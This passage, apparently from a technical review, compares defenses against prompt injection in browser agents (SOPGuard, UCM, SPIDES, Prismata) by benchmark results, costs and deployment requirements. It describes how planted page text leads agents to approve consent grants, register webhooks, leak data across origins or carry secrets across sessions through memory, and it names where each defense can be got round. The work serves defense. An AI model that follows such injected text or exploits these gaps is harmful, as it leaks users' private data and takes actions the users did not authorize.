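- **UCM:** 4.6 to 6.8 percent succeeded, depending on the model.
- **SOPGuard:** 53.2 to 73.2 percent succeeded.

All of UCM's failures came from the false-data attacks, which succeeded 43 to 63 percent of the time. Its low overall failure rate therefore depends on the benchmark including only six such attacks. If half the attacks had used false data and succeeded at the same rates, UCM's overall failure rate would have been more than 20 percent.

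The next table shows the share of ordinary tasks that each agent completed when no attacker was present. It combines the published results for tasks that depend on hidden data and tasks that don't.

| Model | No defense | SOPGuard | UCM | SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 93% | 68% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 86% | 43% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 58% | 49% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 66% | 58% | 69% |
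| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 90% | 56% | 82% |

Agents using SPIDES completed between 67.1 and 86.1 percent of the tasks. For three of the models, this was 5 to 11 percentage points less than with no defense. Claude Opus 5.5 completed more tasks with SPIDES than without it. Anthropic's safety filters had blocked some of its responses to attachments with passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES avoided some of these blocks by keeping the attachments from the main model. The gain therefore doesn't show that hiding text makes agents more capable.

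The comparison is slightly unfair to UCM. Its isolated model can't return text, so the agent fails tasks that need a phrase from a review or a message. In Nikolić and colleagues' tests on GitLab, the agent completed these tasks when the user could approve the text first, but MicroNet tested UCM without that option.

Zverev and colleagues designed both SPIDES and the benchmark, and gave SPIDES perfect labels on every site. The 0 percent result therefore shows that the rules work when the labels are right, but not how SPIDES would perform on the real web.

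### Why SOPGuard scored 0 percent in one paper and over 50 in the other

The two papers counted different things. Wang and colleagues counted cases in which the agent typed private data from one origin into a page from another, which is what SOPGuard checks for. In MicroNet, only 17 of the 56 attacks are attempts to leak data between origins. Another 11 are aimed at leaking data within one origin, and the remaining 28 at causing an unauthorized action, which may not involve data from another origin.

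SOPGuard does little to address those 39 attacks, which make up 70 percent of the benchmark and account for most of the gap. With Claude Sonnet 5, however, an average of 41 attacks succeeded, so at least two leaks between origins must also have got through. The published breakdown doesn't show how.

The attackers also differed. Wang and colleagues' planted text had to get a real model to follow it, while MicroNet's attacker took control of any model that read an instruction. The figures of 53.2 to 73.2 percent therefore show how much SOPGuard depends on the model to resist attacks, not how often SOPGuard would fail in everyday use.

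### Prismata

In *Prismata*, Villa, Tan and colleagues use language models to label which parts of a page to trust, so website operators don't have to. A hostile comment could be written to make the labeling model mark it as trusted. The system reduces this risk by controlling what each model sees.

A web page is a tree, in which a button might sit inside a form, inside a section, inside the page. Besides removing the kinds of content that the task doesn't need, Prismata uses this structure in two checks:

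- **Buttons and links:** For each one, a model sees the user's task and the path from the top of the tree to that element, but nothing else on the page. It decides whether the task requires the element. An attacker's comment elsewhere on the page can't influence this.
- **Authorship:** Another model works down the tree and labels each part before seeing what is inside it. If it reaches a section headed "Reviews", it marks everything inside as user content without reading the reviews. No part can receive more trust than the part that contains it.

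Ordinary code then enforces the result by removing content or making it read-only.

The protection fails if the attacker's text lies on the path to a button and nothing above the text indicates that strangers wrote it. Villa and colleagues looked for such cases in 5,664 real pages. Of about 90,400 paths to untrusted content, 1.2 percent led on to something the agent could click or fill in, and only 94 of those (about 0.1 percent of all the paths) lacked any such indication. This is encouraging, but language models did the classifying in this study too, so their mistakes could affect the estimate.

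Prismata reduced the average success rate from 85.5 to 0.7 percent for attacks that used pop-ups to lure the agent to a malicious website. When there was no attack, the agent completed 26.6 percent of its tasks with Prismata and 29.9 percent without it, a relative drop of about one ninth. In a smaller test, Prismata also blocked versions of the attacks that were adapted to it. The results on WASP provide little evidence of Prismata's effectiveness, because only one of the 21 attacks in that test worked without it.

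Prismata's checks add a fair amount of time and expense. In a test with 20 tasks, the agent's own requests to its model took 1,781 seconds and Prismata's took another 2,347, though many of these can run at the same time. Model costs rose by 47 percent, even though Prismata reused its decisions on similar pages.

### Four defenses against the same two chains

None of the four papers tested Hossen's attacks, but their published rules give a fair idea of what would happen. The table assumes that the labels are correct and that the model would otherwise follow the attacker's note.

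| Defense | Consent grant, when the user asked for a summary | Webhook, when the user asked for any pending setup |
|---|---|---|
| SOPGuard | Doesn't notice the approval click | Asks before the agent types the address |
| UCM | Hides the note from the agent | Hides the address unless the user approves the text |
| SPIDES | Hides the note, and asks the user if the agent reveals it | Hides the address, but may let the agent submit it unseen |
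| Prismata | Probably disables the approval button, because a summary doesn't need it | Probably allows the registration, because the task includes setup |

SOPGuard checks where typed text came from, while Prismata checks whether the task calls for a button. Neither does the other's check, so combining the two kinds would in theory cover both chains, although the webhook would still depend on the user's answer to a pop-up.

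### What these defenses require

#### Labels from website operators

SPIDES and the main version of UCM work only on sites whose operators label their pages. The initial labeling need not be much work. Nikolić and colleagues marked all the untrusted content on GitLab, Reddit and Booking.com with 15 to 30 rules per site. Zverev and colleagues compare the labels to the accessibility information that many sites already provide for screen readers.

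Operators also have to keep the labels up to date. If a shop adds a section for customer questions and doesn't label it, SPIDES treats whatever strangers write there as trusted. Treating unlabeled content as untrusted would be safer, but it would hide most of the page on sites with only partial labels. Websites have had little incentive to publish the sitemaps that ceLLMate needs, and they could have little incentive to add these labels too.

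Software could write the labels instead. Nikolić and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the structure of pages with all the text removed, so that nothing on them could mislead it. It found every kind of untrusted element on Reddit but missed about 7 percent of the kinds on Booking.com and 10 percent on GitLab. These rates are too high for a defense meant to block every attack, because missing a single kind could mean missing every comment.

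#### A list of trusted origins

SPIDES users also have to keep the list of trusted origins correct. If they leave out a site where they have an account, SPIDES treats their private data there as public and applies the weaker rule to clicks. If they include a hostile site, its owner can label an attack as trusted. Users could start from a public database of reputable sites, but someone would still have to add sites such as a small employer's billing system or a local clinic.

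#### Approvals

In MicroNet, SPIDES prompted the user an average of 1.84 times per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. Someone who gave an agent ten of these tasks a day would see about 18 prompts. The tests assumed an ideal user who approves every legitimate request and rejects every request an attacker has influenced. The 0 percent attack rate depends on that assumption, and real users who face 18 prompts a day won't judge every one correctly.

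Zverev and colleagues tested a version of UCM whose isolated model could return text as a hidden variable. This version never asked the user anything, and it also blocked every attack. On the four models with complete figures, its task completion rate was about 8 to 13 percentage points lower than that of SPIDES. It may still be the better choice for people who approve prompts without reading them.

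#### Text instead of screenshots

SPIDES and Prismata are built for agents that read a page as text. An agent that works from screenshots would still see the review that SPIDES had replaced with a variable. Villa and colleagues think their method could extend to images but haven't tried it. UCM hides content before the browser draws the page, so it also works for agents that use screenshots.

These defenses also limit what an agent can do. SPIDES never lets the agent run code in a page. This rule would have stopped the script in Zenity Labs' Slack takeover, but it also prevents legitimate uses of scripts.

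#### Memory between sessions

Labels help only as long as the software keeps them. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes an agent that saves a confidential revenue forecast to its memory and copies it into a report in a later session. Fides, an information-flow system for agents, didn't connect the two sessions because its labels had disappeared when the first one ended. The proposed remedy is to save the labels with the memory. Agentic browsers need something similar because several already carry statements from one conversation into the next.
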